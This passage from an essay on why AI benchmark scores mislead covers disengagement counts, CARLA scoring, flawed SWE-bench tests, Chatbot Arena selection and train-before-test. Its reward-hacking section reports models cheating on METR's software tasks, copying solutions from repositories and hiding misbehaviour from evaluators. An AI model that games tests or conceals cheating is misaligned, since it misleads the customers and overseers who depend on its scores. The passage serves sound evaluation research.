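The count leaves out where the cars drove, so better statistics would not have fixed the comparison. A car might need a takeover every 5,000 miles in a city centre and every 50,000 in a quiet suburb. If it drives 50,000 miles in each, it will have about 11 takeovers, or one every 9,100 miles. If its owner moves 40,000 of the city miles to the suburb, the figure rises to about 26,300 miles, even though the car has not improved. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the robotaxi company Cruise, criticised the metric in *The Disengagement Myth* (2020), and Waymo also said publicly that it was a poor way to compare companies.

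The count also leaves out what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. In its report for 2015, Google described 69 takeovers in which drivers had acted for safety. It simulated each one and found that the car would have hit something in 13. Early takeovers make the road safer but worsen the count, so a company that wants a good count has a reason to tell its safety drivers to wait.

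Counting crashes per mile removes a driver's reason to wait too long, since waiting too long leads to more crashes. However, it doesn't account for the choice of roads, and it requires far more driving to produce meaningful results. A fair comparison needs crashes per mile for each type of road.

Simulation allows every system to drive the same routes, but the scoring formula still matters. CARLA is a widely used driving simulator with a public leaderboard. Its original *driving score* for a route is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. The final score is the average over all routes.

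Completion grows in proportion to distance, but the penalties multiply together, so a weak driver may score higher by stopping early. In the example below, the car hits another vehicle once every 2 km on a 10 km route. The second column of scores uses a different rule, which divides completion by 1 plus 0.7 times the number of collisions.

| Distance before stopping | Collisions | Original rule | Division rule |
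|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 1 | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| 4 km | 2 | **14.4** | 16.7 |
| 6 km | 3 | 13.0 | 19.4 |
| 8 km | 4 | 10.4 | 21.1 |
| 10 km | 5 | 7.8 | **22.2** |

Under the original rule, the car gets nearly twice as many points for parking after 4 km as for finishing. If collisions happen at a steady rate, stopping early raises the score of any car that would have more than about two collisions on the full route. Systems that drive well are unaffected, so the flaw matters most when a benchmark is new and every system does badly on it. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, whose system came first in one track of the 2024 CARLA Challenge, pointed out a flaw of this kind in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) and proposed a change. Version 2.1 of the leaderboard uses a division rule.

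Division removes the reward for parking, because with a steady collision rate the score always rises with distance. Its weakness is that the car in the last row gains about one point for driving another 2 km and hitting a fifth vehicle. A designer who dislikes this could end the route at the first serious collision, but the test would then not show how the car would have handled the rest of the route.

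### Audit the scorer

An index with a sensible formula can still reward the wrong thing if its scorer is inaccurate. Zhu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of validity. *Outcome validity* means that a run passes if and only if it solved the task, and *task validity* means that a system can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Of the ten popular agent benchmarks they examined, seven had faults of each kind. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming, an agent could score 100% without completing any of the work.

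SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of coding agents. It takes real faults from open-source projects and checks each repair with the project's own tests, which the agent can't see. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 problems and kept the 500 that seemed sound. Yet in February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: faulty tests and models that had been trained on the solutions.

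Readers can easily mistake the post's best-known figure, 59.4%, for the share of the benchmark that is faulty. OpenAI audited 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. That is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark:

| Flaw | Problems | Share of the 138 audited | Share of all 500 |
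|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require details that the task never stated | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| Tests check for functions that the task never requested | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |

In one problem, the tests required a function name that the description did not mention, so they rejected any repair that used a different name.

The 16.4% is a minimum, because OpenAI audited only problems that a model tended to fail. This kind of audit works well for finding tests that reject correct repairs, but it tends to miss tests that accept incorrect ones. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research on the second fault, which found that agents had passed 5.2% of the benchmark's tasks without a correct repair. They estimate that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong.

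If nobody could honestly pass the 82 flawed problems, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room to measure progress, and a score of 90% would have been a warning sign. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning mentioned a setting that the description did not require and that came from a later version of the software.

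OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each recite parts of some problems or solutions. It elicited these using another model, which was given the solutions and had up to 15 rounds to try different prompts. This is good evidence that the models had seen the material in training, but it doesn't show how many points memory added to their scores in an ordinary test.

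OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, as the replacement, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a panel of engineers found 249. Meanwhile, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

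By those numbers, the leading model passed many broken tasks. A score of 80.3% leaves about 144 failures, so the model must have passed at least 56 of the 200 broken tasks, or 105 of the 249. Some of these passes can be explained by tests that check too little, but the automated review found that fault in only about 30 tasks and the engineers in about 69. The remaining passes, at least 26 by the review's count and 36 by the engineers', came on tasks with hidden or misleading requirements, which the model must have guessed or remembered.

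Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories, The Decoder reports. A new benchmark fixes the old one's known faults, but it also becomes the next target for developers.

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard should come with an *audit trail*, a record of what reviewers found, any unstated requirements in the tests, how the designers limited leaks, and how systems score on the cleaner tasks alone. OpenAI published its findings on both benchmarks but not its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't calculate scores for the cleaner tasks.

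Models with the same overall score can differ on clean tasks. If two models each solved 400 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, but one solved 31 of the 82 flawed problems and the other solved none, their scores on the remaining 418 would be 88% and 96%. But an auditor who removes only tasks that one developer's model failed will favour that developer. The audit should therefore cover a random sample of passes and failures from several developers' models.

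Some evaluators have changed the standard of success instead of repairing the tests. They ask whether a *maintainer*, one of the people who decide what goes into a project, would merge the AI's code. A maintainer may reject a fix that passes every test because it is unreadable, duplicates existing code or alters something unrelated. In March 2026 METR reported that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. FrontierCode, one of the tests in the Artificial Analysis index, applies a similar idea in its blocking checks.

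Review by maintainers catches faults that nobody thought to write a test for, and it doesn't penalise an unexpected but sound solution. But it is slow and expensive, and two maintainers may disagree. It also gives the agent a new incentive to please the reviewer. If the reviewer doesn't run the code, a tidy change with a confident explanation may score higher than a correct repair. Combining review with tests reduces that risk.

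### Look for selection

A score can also mislead when a developer leaves its other results unpublished. Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, shows a user two anonymous replies to the same prompt, asks which is better, and turns the votes into ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that a few large developers could test many private versions there and publish only the one they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

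Luck alone makes it worthwhile to test many versions of a model and report only the highest rating. If 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. With ten versions, it would be about 15 points too high.

In practice, versions differ. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of the 27 will appear about 45 points above the average version. Of those points, 9 are luck and 36 reflect a real difference, but only in how much voters prefer its replies. In April 2025, a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation ranked second on the leaderboard. The downloadable version later ranked about thirty places lower.

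Singh and colleagues also found that private testing gave developers data. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. A developer can train on those prompts and votes, which should raise its model's arena rating more than the model's usefulness elsewhere.

LMArena disputed the size of the effect and argued that new votes after release correct a rating that started high by luck. They do if the published rating uses only the new votes and the released model is the one that was tested. But new votes can't correct for choosing a model because it suits voters' taste, since the new voters have much the same taste as the old ones. LMArena also offers ratings that adjust for the length and formatting of replies, which removes some of the advantage of long answers full of headings. Developers then gain more from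 qualities the adjustment doesn't measure, such as flattery.

An evaluator who suspects selection should ask how many versions the developer tested and what happened to the others. If the developer won't say, a fresh private test of the released version is the best substitute.

### Decide in advance how to count cheating

Developers made the selection on Chatbot Arena, but the system under test can also exploit a scorer by itself. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) uses *reward hacking* for any unintended strategy that scores well. It finds that models increasingly cheat on tests, and that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. Training can make this worse, because a model that succeeds by cheating receives the same reward as one that does the work.

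In June 2026 this made one of the best-known indices in AI almost unusable. METR (2026) was testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks, where it counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same software. The model's 50% time horizon depended on what METR did with those runs:

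| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures, but it did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. How the attempts are counted also determines which model ranks higher. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* puts Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is above the first of Sol's figures and far below the last.

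What the index measures depends on how cheating is scored. Suppose a system passes 50 of 100 runs honestly, fails 20 honestly and cheats in 30. Counting cheating as failure gives 50%, the share of jobs a customer would get done properly. But the system might have solved some of the 30 honestly if the loophole had not been there, so 50% may understate its ability. Counting cheating as success gives 80% and rewards behaviour the customer doesn't want.

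Leaving the 30 runs out gives 50/70, or 71%. That assumes the system would have done as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly when it is stuck. For Sol, leaving out such runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks it most needed, which is why the interval is so wide.

Counting cheating as failure is the least cautious of the three treatments when the claim is that a system is too weak to be dangerous, because a model that finds a hidden fault in its test environment has shown some skill at finding faults. METR concluded that Sol was not far beyond existing models by relying on other evidence, namely the long-term trend and results on other benchmarks that OpenAI had shared.

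Penalising cheating also creates an incentive to hide it. If METR's checks caught 80% of the 30 cheating runs in the example, the other six would count as passes and the score would be 56%. Better detection would lower the score even if the model stayed the same, and a model could raise its score by hiding its cheating better. METR noted that OpenAI's incident reports described attempts to hide misbehaviour, and warned that it might worry more if future models showed much less of this behaviour. A fall in detected cheating may mean that models are cheating less or hiding it better.

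Closing the loophole and running the task again is the best repair, because it gives a new result, so nobody has to argue about how to count the old one. It takes time, and the model may find another loophole. Clearer instructions can also help, since METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks affect how often models cheat. The evaluator should set the rule for counting cheating runs before anyone sees the results, and should report the number of those runs so that readers can apply a different rule.

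### When rankings survive bad scores

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, accepts much of this criticism but still defends them. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, and thinks they have driven progress anyway. He explains that a benchmark can rank systems correctly even when the scores are wrong, and that researchers comparing methods need only the ranking.

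The best evidence comes from image recognition. By 2019 researchers had been competing on the same ImageNet test images for years, and many suspected that the winning classifiers had just adapted to them. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new images by the original procedure and retested the classifiers. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, so the old scores had overstated accuracy on new images. But the ranking hardly changed, and each point gained on the old images corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ones. This suggests that the leaders had not merely adapted to the old images, because then their accuracy should have fallen the most.

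In *ImageNot* (2024), Hardt and Olawale Salaudeen built a dataset as large as ImageNet, with different kinds of objects and noisier labels, and trained well-known classifier designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

This evidence applies less well to language models. Those classifiers all learned from the same training images, while each language model developer chooses its own text and may include practice material for the test. Unequal preparation, like grading errors, can change the ranking when it favours some systems over others. An image classifier also can't look for the answer key the way GPT-5.6 Sol did.

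To correct for unequal preparation, Hardt and his colleagues proposed *train-before-test*, in which the evaluator gives every model the same extra training on a benchmark's kind of task before comparing them. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), they applied this to 61 models and 24 benchmarks and found that the benchmarks ranked the models much more similarly than before. But the method measures how good a model could become with extra training, which is of limited interest to a customer who will use the model as it comes. Outsiders also can't give this training to most of the leading closed models.

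Rankings on benchmarks that measure different things need not agree at all. Among seven models, Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off: models that were better at recognising R-Judge's harmless records tended to do worse on AgentHarm's safety score, with a rank correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 showed a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other, so comparing rankings across a handful of models can easily suggest a pattern that isn't there.

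A correct ranking is enough for a researcher choosing between two training methods, or for a customer who has already decided to buy one of five systems. It isn't enough for a customer who may decide to buy none, or for a regulator who has set a pass mark. If the pass mark is 80% and every score is 12 points too high, a system that scores 85% will pass when it should fail, even if it is the best available.
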